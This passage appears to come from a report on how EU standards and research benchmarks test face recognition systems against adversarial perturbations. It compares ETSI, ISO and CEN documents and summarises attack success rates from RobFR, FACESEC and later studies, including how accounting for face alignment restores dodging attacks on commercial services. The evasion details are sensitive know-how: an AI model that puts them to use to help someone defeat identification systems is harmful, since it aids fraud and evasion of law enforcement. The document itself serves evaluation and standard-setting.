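The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has published the most detailed list of attacks. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) has headings for 19 adversarial attack techniques. Twelve, including the gradient sign method and PGD, require full knowledge of the model, and seven require none. The document has no heading for attacks that require partial knowledge, such as knowing which kind of network a vendor uses but not its parameters.

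It also addresses when a tester may stop, which matters because a failed attack may only mean that the tester gave up too soon. Some of its criteria come from ordinary software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program their tests have run. The equivalent for a neural network is neuron coverage, roughly the share of its units that the test inputs have activated. This seems a poor guide to resistance to attack, and ETSI's reference list includes a 2019 paper titled *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. Other criteria use mathematical measures of how much the output can change when the input changes.

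ETSI also describes a difficulty it calls the test oracle problem, which is that a tester doesn't always know the correct output. Face recognition tests largely avoid this problem because the tester normally knows who is in each photograph.

The document is a technical report, so it describes methods but does not require their use. It also covers only machine-learning components, not their integration with the rest of the system, although the AI Act regulates whole systems. A laboratory could use it to draw up a list of attacks, but would still have to decide which ones to run, for how long and with what budget.

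ETSI has also published EN 304 223, a standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI. It covers threats such as data poisoning and model manipulation throughout a system's life. ETSI was still developing the companion document on conformity assessment when the industry association techUK described the standard in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

### How biometric tests count errors

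Biometric testing is older than the AI Act and has more settled methods. The ISO/IEC 19795 series on biometric performance defines the error rates and distinguishes three types of evaluation. *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU*, a policy brief from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and police databases, explains these types. In a technology evaluation, testers run algorithms on a stored database under laboratory conditions. A scenario evaluation measures the whole system in a standardised simulation of its intended setting. An operational evaluation takes place at a real site with the people who use the system.

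A perturbation test fits most easily into a technology evaluation, because the tester can compute changes to stored images and repeat the test on every product. But a technology evaluation would leave out the rest of the system, which might weaken the perturbation. A scenario evaluation would include it but cost more. A tester could reasonably attack the algorithm thoroughly on stored images, then run a smaller sample through the complete system.

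eu-LISA also separates evaluation from certification. An evaluation measures how well a system performs under defined conditions, while a certification establishes whether it complies with fixed requirements, which often include minimum performance. Research papers on adversarial perturbations are evaluations in this sense. Conformity assessment under the AI Act is closer to certification, and therefore needs a pass mark that the papers had no reason to set.

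ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks, in which somebody shows the camera a mask, a printed photograph or another deception. Its two main error rates for detection software are the share of attacks accepted as genuine and the share of genuine faces rejected as attacks. Both are needed because a detector that rejected everybody would have a perfect score against attackers. For the same reason, a test of defences against pixel changes should measure how many unaltered photographs they reject.

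Testers under ISO/IEC 30107-3 calculate the attack error rate separately for each kind of attack instrument. Suppose a laboratory tries four perturbation methods 100 times each, and they succeed 2, 3, 1 and 40 times. The average success rate is 11.5%, but an attacker who knows about the fourth method will use only that one and succeed 40% of the time. Testers should likewise report each perturbation method separately and apply the pass mark to the one with the highest success rate.

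### Grading attacks by effort

Injection attacks bypass the camera by feeding an image or video directly into the system. CEN/TS 18099, published in November 2024, is a European technical specification for testing whether a product detects these attacks. It has three levels, Basic, Substantial and High, according to Biometric Update's *Identomat proves IAD capability with High-level certification against CEN/TS 18099*. An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is in development.

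Its most useful feature is a method of scoring attacks, which David Yambay of the testing laboratory iBeta describes in Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). Each attack gets weights for factors such as the time and expertise it takes, and the total determines its test level. From memory, Yambay puts the Substantial level at totals of up to 39 and the High level at up to 49. Substantial attacks include a virtual webcam that plays a prepared video to the system. For High attacks, iBeta modifies the phone's operating system so that a file replaces the camera feed. A test at one level also covers the attacks from lower levels.

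A perturbation test could use the same scheme. Suppose a laboratory gave 20 points to an attack computed on a freely available face network, and 45 points to one that requires the vendor's secret parameters. A Substantial test would include only the first attack, and a High test would include both. If the parameters leaked, the second attack might drop to 30 points, and every later Substantial test would have to include it. Yambay regards this as an advantage, since the scores can change with the technology without a new edition of the standard.

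Scores for expertise would probably fall faster for perturbations than for masks. Making a good mask takes skill every time, but once a researcher publishes working code for a perturbation, others can run it with much less skill. A laboratory would therefore have to review its scores often.

The scheme certifies particular products, such as the Android software of the identity verification company Persona, which received a High-level certificate. Biometric Update's *Persona earns High-level IAD certification under European biometric standard* reports that the laboratory used at least 15 types of attack material, including deepfakes, synthetic faces and spliced video clips, and at least three methods of injecting them. The laboratory also checked that the software still worked for real users. These minimum numbers make it harder for a laboratory to pass a product after one easy attack. But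 the published account gives no success rates, so an outsider can't tell how close any of the attacks came to succeeding.

The same article mentions research by Persona and the University at Buffalo on how people carry out such fraud. Injection attacks more often presented a real face than an AI-generated one, and most used a basic virtual camera. Attackers apparently do whatever is easiest, which is a reason to include easy attacks in any perturbation test. It doesn't justify leaving out difficult ones, because a person on a terrorism watchlist may be willing to try harder than an ordinary fraudster.

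### Where perturbations fall between the schemes

Slides by Kévin Carta, who edited CEN/TS 18099, show nine points where a biometric system can be attacked. According to the slides, ISO/IEC 30107 covers one point, the presentation to the camera, and CEN/TS 18099 covers another, the injection of data. Neither covers the other seven, which include changes to the enrolled reference images, the database and the comparison score.

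An adversarial perturbation is a property of the image, so it doesn't belong to any single point on this map. An attacker might print the image and show it to the camera, inject it behind the camera, or plant it in the gallery. Police software for searching with pictures from the internet is a particularly awkward case because an officer loads the perturbed picture in the normal way. Nobody has bypassed a camera, so even a perfect injection detector would have nothing to detect.

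Copying the injection rules word for word would also miss some successful attacks. CEN/TS 18099 leaves out attack material that a system rejects for poor quality (CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024)). This makes sense for a bank checking a customer's selfie, since a rejected fraudster doesn't get an account. But if a surveillance system discards a face as too poor to search, a wanted person walks past unrecognised, which is the aim of a dodging attack. A perturbation test for remote identification should therefore count such rejections as successful attacks, at least where the system would have accepted the unaltered image.

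### Compulsory tests for systems outside Article 15

The EU already requires tests of biometric systems under attack, but for a different set of products. Trust service providers, such as companies that issue the certificates behind legally binding electronic signatures, have to establish who their customers are, often by comparing a selfie with an identity document. ETSI's *Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (TS 119 461, 2025) contains the rules for doing so.

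Singal (2026) reports in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* that qualified trust service providers (QTSPs) have until the end of 2026 to obtain tests of presentation attacks, injection attacks and matching performance. The rules refer to CEN/TS 18099 for injection attacks and ISO/IEC 19795-1 for matching. For presentation attacks, they use ISO/IEC 19989-3, on the security evaluation of biometric systems, instead of ISO/IEC 30107-3. They set no universal error threshold. Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* reports that the injection test must reach the High level for the more demanding Extended level of identity proofing, which companies need to issue credentials for the EU's new digital identity wallets.

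A product could pass all three tests even if nobody had computed a perturbation against its matching network. The attack tests mainly check whether the software detects a mask or an injected video, and the performance test uses ordinary images.

The scope of the rules is odd compared with that of the AI Act. Identity checks for electronic signatures have a deadline, named test methods and laboratories ready to test them, but they are not subject to Article 15 of the Act because they are a form of verification. Remote identification systems will be subject to it from December 2027, and no test method has been set for them so far.

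The ETSI rules still show how lawmakers can make attack testing work. They name existing test documents, require an independent laboratory and set a date. According to Qoobiss, a vendor preparing for the tests, they also require a new evaluation at least every two years. For perturbations, a fixed interval would be too slow on its own. It would help to also retest when there is a new version of the network or a much better attack. ETSI is turning the specification into a European standard, EN 319 461, and the July 2026 version was still a draft under review (Innovatrics' *ETSI TS 119 461*).

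### Who could run the test in Europe

A written procedure also needs laboratories, test images, and results that buyers can compare. eu-LISA calls biometric evaluation in the EU "fragmented and inconsistent" and finds that public authorities rely mainly on NIST, the US standards institute. NIST began building common datasets and protocols for face recognition in the 1990s. Its vendor tests compare many companies' algorithms on the same data, and governments around the world use the results.

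NIST designs these evaluations around the needs of US agencies, and eu-LISA warns that Europeans can't be sure of continued access to the results. Apart from NIST, few organisations systematically test resistance to presentation attacks or to morphing, which means blending two people's faces into one passport photograph so that both can use it. Good results against morphing would not prove much about resistance to adversarial perturbations, because a morph works by containing real features of both faces, not by exploiting a network's gradients.

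Germany, France and the Netherlands have public institutions that evaluate biometric technology, but they work on a small scale compared with NIST and mostly don't publish their results. Vendors test their own products on their own data. Commercial laboratories usually test one vendor's system at a time and disclose neither the protocol nor the images. eu-LISA also warns that private certification could involve conflicts of interest. The field is small enough that Carta, who edited the injection standard, also directs the laboratory whose certification arm issued Persona's certificate. This overlap is a good argument for publishing methods and results, though it doesn't make the certificate wrong.

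Test images may be the hardest thing to obtain. European data protection law generally limits the use of personal data to the purpose for which an authority collected it. eu-LISA has a clear legal basis for testing with real data from the Entry/Exit System, which registers travellers from outside the EU, but not with data from the other large databases it manages. Synthetic faces might avoid the problem, though the agency strongly recommends real operational data for measuring accuracy.

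eu-LISA proposes a common European repository of biometric data, followed by a central testing platform with standard protocols. Its brief is limited to technology evaluations and concentrates on the accuracy of the comparison algorithm, so a perturbation test would be an addition to the plan. It would be a fairly natural one, as the platform would already hold suitable images and the vendors' algorithms in a secure place.

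### What each document specifies

| Document | Status | What it specifies | What a perturbation test would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282, AI cybersecurity | Draft; enquiry closed July 2026 | Definitions; clauses on adversarial testing, attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria, with only the headings public | Probably a budget and pass mark for face recognition |
| prEN 18229-5, AI robustness | Project registered August 2026 | Nothing public beyond the title | Everything |
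| ISO/IEC 24029-3, statistical methods | Draft of December 2025 | Misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation; thresholds set in advance and justified | Norm, budget, attack effort, pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, formal methods | Published 2023 | How to select, apply and manage methods of proof | A budget to prove resistance against |
| ETSI TR 104 066, security testing of AI | Technical report, 2024 | Attack techniques grouped by attacker knowledge; stop criteria | A choice of attacks; a test of the whole system |
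| ISO/IEC 19795-1, biometric performance | Published 2021 | Error rates; three types of evaluation | An attack |
| ISO/IEC 30107-3, presentation attacks | Published | Separate error rates for each kind of attack instrument | Attacks that don't pass through the camera |
| CEN/TS 18099, injection attacks | Published November 2024 | Weights for time and expertise; three levels | A measure of how the matching network handles perturbed images |
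| ETSI TS 119 461, identity proofing | Published February 2025 | Which attack and performance tests trust services need, and by when | A perturbation test; an error threshold |
| NIST face evaluations | In use worldwide | Comparisons of many vendors on the same data | Alignment with EU law and the needs of EU authorities |

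## What have benchmarks that attack each system directly found?

Researchers have been running the kind of test that the standards leave undefined. They take ordinary photographs, compute a new perturbation for each one against the system under test, and count how often the system's decision changes. This fits the perturbations to each system's own weaknesses, which a fixed set of previously attacked images can't guarantee. But the tester needs the model's parameters or a good substitute for them, and has to repeat the work for every product.

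Two benchmarks, RobFR (2020) and FACESEC (2021), established this design for face recognition. The networks they tested are now old, but a laboratory could still use their methods. More recent work shows which of their findings still hold.

### How small a change is enough?

For RobFR, Yang and colleagues attacked 15 ordinarily trained networks, nine defended ones and the face comparison services of Microsoft and Tencent. The ordinary networks ranged from about 1 million parameters, small enough for a phone, to about 44 million. The main results come from 6,000 pairs of photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild. The team tested dodging on the half that show the same person and impersonation on the half that show two different people. They repeated the tests on video frames, pairs of frontal and profile photographs, and pairs from the much larger MegaFace collection, and reached similar overall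 conclusions.

The tests used four white-box attacks. The simplest was the fast gradient sign method. The basic iterative method is much like projected gradient descent (PGD) but without a random starting point. The momentum iterative method also adds part of the direction of earlier steps to each new step, which helps the perturbation work on other networks. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that crosses the threshold.

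They measured the size of a change with the maximum norm and a scaled ℓ2 norm. The scaled ℓ2 norm is a kind of average change across the image, so it allows a large change in one place if the rest of the image hardly changes.

Many attack studies fix a budget and report a success rate. Yang and colleagues also looked for the smallest budget that worked on each pair, by raising the budget until the attack succeeded and then halving the remaining range ten times. The median of these budgets is the size of change at which the attack succeeds on half the pairs. The table gives some of these medians in colour levels, using the basic iterative method for the maximum-norm columns and the Carlini–Wagner attack for the ℓ2 column.

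| Network or defence | Accuracy on clean pairs | Dodging, maximum norm | Impersonation, maximum norm | Dodging, ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.2% | 1.17 | 1.31 | 0.54 |
| MobileFace | 99.5% | 1.44 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 1.53 | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| ResNet50 | 99.7% | 1.59 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| JPEG compression before recognition | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 | 0.75 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 | 1.86 |
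| Adversarial training with PGD | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 |
| Adversarial training with TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.38 |

Changing each pixel value by less than two levels out of 255, which nobody would notice by eye, was enough to make every ordinary network fail on half the pairs. High accuracy on clean photographs gave little protection.

Impersonation took a smaller change than dodging on 14 of the 15 ordinary networks in the maximum-norm tests with the basic iterative method, although Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as harder. The lenient thresholds are a likely reason. MobileNet's threshold, for example, corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.16, so a stranger's score didn't have far to rise, while a genuine match's score usually had a long way to fall. At the stricter thresholds that large galleries need, impersonation would take a larger change and dodging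 a smaller one.

They also conclude that a network's architecture matters more for robustness than its loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. Their figures support this for dodging but not for impersonation. The median budget for impersonation ranged from 0.77 to 1.09 levels among networks with different architectures but the same loss function, and from 0.92 to 1.41 among networks with the same architecture but different loss functions. Both ranges span less than one level, so a provider can't solve the problem by switching to another ordinary network.

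The black-box tests used perturbations of up to 8 levels, computed on one network and tried on the others. Networks with similar architectures tended to fail on the same images. To attack the commercial services, the researchers added their own technique, which hides four small squares around facial landmarks at each step to stop the perturbation from relying too heavily on a region that matters only to the network it was computed on. Against Microsoft's service, dodging succeeded 76.7% of the time and impersonation 65.0%. Tencent's service resisted better, though not reliably. The researchers chose both services' thresholds to suit their test pairs, so customers with other settings would have seen different rates.

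### Adversarial training and its price

In adversarial training, each step computes the perturbations that cause the largest errors in the current network, then adjusts the parameters so that the network handles the perturbed images correctly. Yang and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 8 levels. They ran nine attack steps for each adjustment, so their training needed about ten gradient calculations for every one in ordinary training.

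This training raised the median dodging budget to about 10 levels, six to ten times the figure for the ordinary networks. In the ℓ2 norm, which the training had not used, the improvement was only about two to four times. A provider that knows the norm and budget of the official test can train for them and end up with a system that is noticeably weaker against other changes. Kilany and Mahfouz likewise note that a network trained against one kind of attack may remain vulnerable to others.

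Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean photographs. A score of 91.3% means about 520 errors on the 6,000 pairs, while the best ordinary networks made about 18. Some of the other adversarially trained networks scored lower, down to 85.0%. A watchlist system with that many errors would be of little use, even if it resisted attack well.

JPEG compression barely reduced accuracy, but it didn't protect against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which needed a median change of only 0.75 levels in the ℓ2 norm to dodge recognition, about the same as for an undefended network. The basic iterative method, a weaker attack, needed 1.36 levels, compared with 0.58 to 0.91 for the ordinary networks. A laboratory that ran only the weaker attack would have wrongly concluded that the defence worked.

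### Why a curve says more than one point

Once a tester knows the smallest damaging budget for each pair, they can plot the attack's success rate against budget without running more attacks. The success rate at each budget is the share of pairs whose smallest damaging budget is no larger than that budget. Accuracy under attack is one minus the success rate. The ISO/IEC draft's misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation is one point on the success-rate curve.

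In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) transferred a dodging attack to four older networks. Its average success rate rose with the perturbation budget, from 3.2% of photographs at 8 levels to 25.2% at 12, 59.6% at 16 and 96.3% at 32.

Which of two networks is more accurate can also depend on the attack budget. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested semantic attacks, which use an image generator to change a face's apparent age, pose or lighting slightly. One defence, DOA, trains the network on faces partly covered by computed patches. With a medium-sized edit, a network with this defence recognised 72.7% of people, compared with 69.4% without it. With a larger edit, it recognised 34.5%, compared with 40.5%. These differences could partly be chance, since the test used only 216 pairs, but they illustrate how a test at one budget could favour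 a defence that lowers accuracy at another.

A single budget may also fail to separate systems that all do badly. At 8 levels, a white-box attack would probably defeat almost every pair on all 15 ordinary RobFR networks, so the test would not distinguish a network that typically fails at 1 level from one that typically fails at 1.8.

### What difference does the attacker's knowledge make?

RobFR mainly compared networks. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also varied the attacker. It describes each attack by its type of perturbation and by the attacker's knowledge, goal and capability. Capability here means whether the attacker can compute a separate perturbation for each photograph or has to use the same one for many.

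Their digital attack was PGD, which ran for 40 steps and could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. They also simulated three accessories by allowing unlimited changes within a spectacle frame, within stickers on the cheeks and forehead, or within a coarse colour grid on a face mask. The accessories existed only as pixels, so the results are an upper estimate of what real ones could achieve.

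The benchmark covers five networks, each in a closed-set and an open-set form. A closed-set system can only choose among the people in its training data, here 100 people. An open-set system compares embeddings, as watchlist systems normally do, and can handle people who were not in its training data. The table shows how often PGD succeeded against the closed-set systems.

| Network | Dodging: attacker knows neither | Dodging: knows training data | Dodging: knows architecture | Dodging: knows both | Impersonation: knows neither | Impersonation: knows both |
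|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 40% | 51% | 93% | 94% | 11% | 100% |
| FaceNet | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 100% |
| ArcFace18 | 87% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| ArcFace50 | 87% | 90% | 81% | 99% | 13% | 87% |
| ArcFace101 | 81% | 78% | 86% | 96% | 14% | 96% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing the training data. In their clearest example, the sticker attack on FaceNet succeeded 1% of the time when the attacker knew only the training data and 92% of the time when the attacker knew only the architecture. The pattern is weaker for PGD, and on ArcFace50 an attacker who knew the architecture did worse than one who knew nothing. This is probably because attackers who didn't know the architecture computed their perturbations on four networks at once, which makes a perturbation more likely to work on another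 network, while attackers who knew the architecture used a single surrogate.

Even the attacker who knew neither had considerable help, because the surrogates were trained on other photographs of the same 100 people, which an outsider wouldn't normally have. The high rates in that column may therefore overstate the danger from an outsider.

Impersonation was much harder than dodging for an attacker without inside knowledge, contrary to what RobFR found for white-box attacks. This is partly because of the closed-set design, in which a dodging attack succeeded if the system returned any of 99 wrong names, while an impersonation attack needed it to return a particular one.

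Tong and colleagues also describe open-set systems as more vulnerable than closed-set ones. That was true for the accessories in their zero-knowledge tests on VGGFace and FaceNet, but PGD succeeded less often against the open-set systems. On VGGFace, its success rate was 26% for the open-set version and 40% for the closed-set version. On FaceNet, it was 55% for the open-set version and 83% for the closed-set version. A conformity test for small pixel changes therefore shouldn't rely on their general conclusion.

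PGD attacks succeeded far less often when many photographs had to share one perturbation. On the closed-set ArcFace101, the success rate was 96% with a separate perturbation for each photograph, 91% when five photographs shared one, and 3% when 20 did. This matters for someone who wants to hide a whole collection of photographs with little computation, but anyone with a computer and enough time can compute a separate perturbation for each one.

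The researchers then retrained the closed-set systems with DOA, the patch-based defence. Face-mask patterns still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five systems, so resistance to one type of attack did not reliably predict resistance to another.

### Where current models stand

An attacker who has an ordinary network's parameters can still fool it. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) reports a 100% success rate against the networks used to compute the perturbations.

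Newer architectures don't seem to have solved the problem either. In 2026, Shapira and colleagues attacked seven networks, including a vision transformer, a type that neither RobFR nor FACESEC tested. With medium-sized semantic edits, the networks recognised between 69% and 79% of people in the Labeled Faces in the Wild pairs, down from about 99% on clean photographs. The transformer did best, by less than one percentage point. The largest edits reduced the average to about 46%, but people also found those faces much harder to match, so not all of these failures show a weakness in the networks.

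Shapira and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of clean faces, semantic edits and small pixel perturbations. One network's recognition rate under the medium-sized edit rose from 70.8% to 84.3%, and its rate on clean photographs went from 99.1% to 99.5%, a difference of one pair out of 216. This doesn't show that the loss of accuracy found in RobFR can be avoided, because the gains are against semantic edits and the pixel perturbations had only a small weight in training. The researchers also set the threshold at an FMR of 1%, which is far too lenient for searching a large gallery.

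The most useful recent evidence on transferred pixel perturbations comes from Parlayıcı and colleagues, who took images that an attacker had computed on older networks and scored them on three modern ones. They scored the images once with the whole photograph shrunk to the network's input size, as in many published studies, and once with the face aligned and cropped first, as in deployed systems.

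A standard momentum attack with a budget of 16 levels achieved 40.9% dodging success on the modern networks with the whole photograph, but only 1.9% with alignment. Including the alignment step in the attack's own calculations raised the rate with alignment to 47.3%, so the 1.9% result does not prove that modern networks are robust. With the same modification, the success rate of a stronger attack by the researchers, which concentrates its changes on the face and reaches up to 26 levels in places, rose from 35.1% to 83.9%.

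The original perturbations failed mainly because alignment enlarges the face and samples its pixels at different positions. Cropping removed little of their effect. In one experiment on an older network, moving the sampling positions by half an output pixel weakened the standard attack by 55.5 percentage points. An attacker who knows that a system aligns faces, as almost all do, can prepare for this.

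Attacks on two commercial services showed the same pattern, succeeding far less often than the whole-photograph test predicted. On Face++, that test predicted 72.0% success for the standard attack, but the actual rate was 13.1%, almost exactly what the aligned laboratory test predicted. On Amazon Rekognition, two attacks succeeded 18.0% and 8.0% of the time, compared with predictions of 100% and 72.0%. Accounting for alignment then raised success on Face++ by 27.3 percentage points for one attack and 43.4 for another. The low initial rates are not evidence of progress since Microsoft's 76.7% in 2020, because the services, budgets, thresholds and images all differ.

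Impersonation can succeed even when the match threshold is strict. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, used 100 similarity scores from Amazon Rekognition to reconstruct a face that the service would accept as the target. This usually worked at a confidence threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. Their attack produces a new face instead of a small perturbation, so its success rate doesn't measure how well the service resists perturbations.

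### A commercial assessment in the vendor's own words

Companies already sell tests of this general kind. Advai, which assesses AI systems, describes one in a case study that the UK government published in its portfolio of AI assurance techniques. Advai tested a face verification system, used for authentication, against manipulated images, fake imagery and attacks on the network's internal features. It also checked whether the system could detect attempts to get past its liveness check, which is meant to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera.

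Advai reports that beards, glasses and sex-related features influenced the model too much, and that it recommended more varied training data. It also gave the system a comparative rating that non-technical buyers could use. The *Advai* entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools is a shorter version of the same account.

Advai doesn't name the product or give a perturbation budget, a success rate or a number of trials. An outsider therefore can't check its claim that the assessment improved security, or compare the system with another. The company acknowledges that its attacks may not cover every realistic case and that new attack methods may require retesting. A conformity test would also need to provide for retesting, and it would need to require far more disclosure.

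### What direct testing costs a laboratory

Access to the model's parameters is usually the hardest thing to get, since vendors guard them and a notified body can demand them only as a last resort. Without them, the laboratory may have to send the system many slightly different images and learn from its outputs.

Commercial services limit how fast anyone can send them requests. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) gives a default limit of 10 requests per second for paid use of Microsoft's Azure Face. At that rate, an attack that needed 10,000 requests for each of 1,000 photographs would take more than 11 days. A provider could lift the limit for an official test, and a regulator could require it to.

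Computing time is a smaller problem for pixel attacks when the laboratory has the model's parameters. A RobFR-style search with 20 attack steps and ten halvings takes at least 200 gradient calculations per pair, or 1.2 million for 6,000 pairs. At an assumed 500 calculations per second, one graphics processor would finish in about 40 minutes. Semantic attacks are much slower. Shapira and colleagues needed roughly a day of processor time per network for only 372 pairs. Repairing a weak network takes even more computing time. Each of their defensive training runs occupied eight processors for about four days, and they needed several runs to find good settings.

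Expertise may therefore cost more than equipment. Yang and colleagues had to rewrite the Carlini–Wagner attack for faces, because the original works on classifiers. Parlayıcı and colleagues changed only four lines of attack code to account for alignment, but they first had to work out why the original attack was failing.

A laboratory also has to choose many settings, and some of them can change the result completely:

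| Setting | Source | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attack steps | Yang and colleagues | Median dodging budget for ResNet50 of 2.64 levels with one step and 1.59 with 20 |
| Choice of surrogates | Tong and colleagues | Dodging success on ArcFace50 of 35% with one surrogate and no momentum, and 90% with four surrogates and momentum |
| Threshold | Parlayıcı and colleagues | Impersonation success of 30.2% at thresholds copied from earlier papers and 14.1% at thresholds recalibrated for the test |
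| Alignment | Parlayıcı and colleagues | Dodging success of 17.8% on whole photographs and 42.9% on aligned faces, for an attack computed on aligned faces |

The alignment result shows that a poor choice can change the ranking of attacks as well as their success rates. The attack in that row came a distant last of four on whole photographs but performed about as well as the others on aligned faces. A laboratory that used whole photographs to choose its strongest attack could have discarded a good one.

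*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) compared seven face detectors and found that the choice affected attack success. But Parlayıcı and colleagues, who aligned every face to the same five points, found little difference between two detectors, with success rates of 24.4% and 25.2% for the standard attack. A test procedure that specifies the alignment might therefore let the provider choose the detector.

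## Can a fixed set of attacked images stand in for attacking the system?

A laboratory could avoid most of this work by computing the perturbations once. It would perturb a set of photographs using networks it already has, store the results, and test every system on the same images. To test a new product, the laboratory would then need little expertise and none of the product's gradients or parameters, because it would only have to run the product and count its wrong decisions.

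A fixed set of attacked images works only if the attacks transfer, meaning that perturbations computed on the laboratory's surrogate networks also fool the products under test.

### Why perturbations transfer

Face networks from different developers do the same job and learn from similar photographs, so they respond to many of the same patterns. A change that moves one network's embedding towards a target face will often move another's the same way. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (Zhong and Deng, 2020) compared two kinds of impersonation attack made using a surrogate network. One pushes an image towards a name on the surrogate's list of training identities, and the other pushes it towards the target face's embedding. In one test, the surrogate and the attacked network had the same architecture but different training photographs. Attacks on names fooled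 the attacked network 32% of the time and attacks on embeddings 66%, probably because each network has its own list of names, while embeddings represent faces in general.

A perturbation also depends on quirks of the surrogate that other networks don't share. To reduce this dependence, Zhong and Deng switched off a random selection of the surrogate's internal outputs at each step, so that the perturbation had to work on many slightly different networks. The resulting perturbations transferred better but were less effective on the surrogate itself. An image designed to work on many systems is therefore likely to be less effective against any one of them than an image computed for that system.

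In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2022), Zhou, Ling and colleagues measured how well attacks transferred between four networks. They ran impersonation attacks on 1,000 different-person pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, with a budget of 10 levels and a threshold set at an FMR of 0.1%. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the success rate of a basic iterative attack, and the second is the rate with four added techniques that improve transfer.

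| Surrogate | Tested on FaceNet | Tested on MobileFace | Tested on IRSE50 | Tested on IR152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 100% | 4.9% → 31.8% | 11.9% → 52.5% | 7.2% → 38.5% |
| MobileFace | 6.7% → 45.4% | 100% | 65.4% → 99.0% | 4.4% → 27.1% |
| IRSE50 | 12.7% → 59.3% | 74.4% → 99.1% | 100% | 27.3% → 71.5% |
| IR152 | 8.8% → 39.6% | 5.2% → 29.6% | 28.8% → 64.2% | 100% |

If a laboratory built its set on MobileFace with the improved attack, it would find IRSE50 almost defenceless and IR152 fairly resistant, although a direct attack defeats both every time. The scores would mostly reflect how much each network resembles MobileFace.

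### Networks trained to resist attack

A fixed set also has to distinguish a network with a good defence from one that merely differs from the surrogate. Zhou and colleagues adversarially trained all four networks and tested them with images computed on the ordinary versions. Impersonation images from one attack, computed on IRSE50, fooled the ordinary MobileFace 98.4% of the time and the adversarially trained one 26.3%. But dodging images computed on FaceNet fooled the adversarially trained IR152 more often than the ordinary one, 70.4% of the time compared with 57.1%.

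Even the fall to 26.3% is hard to interpret. The retrained network may be more robust, or it may have different weaknesses that the stored images don't exploit. Only attacking it directly, as Yang and colleagues did with defended networks in RobFR, could show which is true.

### An early public set

Zhong and Deng also published a fixed set, TALFW, made by perturbing 4,069 photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. They chose the photographs so that a small number would affect as many of the 6,000 standard pairs as possible. An ArcFace network's accuracy fell from 99.8% on the original pairs to 63.5% on TALFW. The accuracy of Amazon's service fell from 99.5% to 69.3%, and the Microsoft, Baidu and Face++ services scored between 70.9% and 73.9% on TALFW.

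In Zhong and Deng's tests, an undefended network scored 54.2%, compared with 78.0% when the images were blurred first and 82.2% with adversarial training. Yet *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that adversarially trained networks did hardly better on TALFW than undefended ones. The results may differ because Zhong and Deng trained their network on the same basic attack that they had extended to make TALFW, so the training images were similar to the test images. A provider could likewise train its system on the attack behind any published set.

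### Selecting images that predict a direct attack

A system's accuracy on TALFW doesn't show what a direct attack would have found. Zhang and Sun built their test suite, RobFace, to predict the result of a direct attack. It covers eight kinds of change: perturbations limited by the maximum norm or the ℓ2 norm, added glasses, added face masks, and changes in lighting, age, pose and radial distortion (bending of the image by a lens).

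They started with 6,000 pairs of photographs and one surrogate. For each pair, an algorithm altered one face over 100 steps and saved each version that changed the surrogate's score more than any earlier one. The saved images ranged from almost harmless to very damaging. For glasses that cover up to 5% of the image, this produced about 600,000 candidates.

The next step was to choose a small subset. Zhang and Sun attacked five networks directly with PGD and recorded a reference score r(h) for each network h, which is the share of pairs it still decided correctly. The corresponding score on a stored set T is:

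r̃(h) = (attacked pairs in T that h decides correctly) / (all attacked pairs in T)

A genetic algorithm then searched for the set of images whose five scores r̃ correlated most closely with the five reference scores r. It repeatedly combined and altered possible sets and kept the best ones. The researchers also favoured images that fooled many networks and sets that spread the networks' scores widely. For the glasses, 2,334 images remained.

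Both stages were necessary. With the full method, the correlation for glasses was 0.90 across all the networks. It fell to 0.19 when the researchers replaced the candidates with random ones, and to 0.54 when they selected for correlation alone. In that last case, the correlation was 1.0 on the five networks used for selection but −0.83 on the others, so a set that performs well on the networks used to build it can rank new ones in nearly reverse order.

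The full method gave overall correlations of 0.99 for masks, age, pose and lighting, 0.97 for radial distortion and the ℓ2 norm, and 0.92 for the maximum norm. These figures include the networks used for selection. On the remaining networks alone, the average was 0.95, but there were only three or four of them. Two unrelated, normally distributed sets of scores would reach a correlation of at least 0.95 about 10% of the time with three networks and 2.5% with four. Similar results for eight kinds of change make pure luck unlikely, but a regulator would want results from many more networks.

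Zhang and Sun also compared RobFace with estimates of the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input. These estimates apply only to the two norms. The correlations were much lower, at 0.48 and 0.63.

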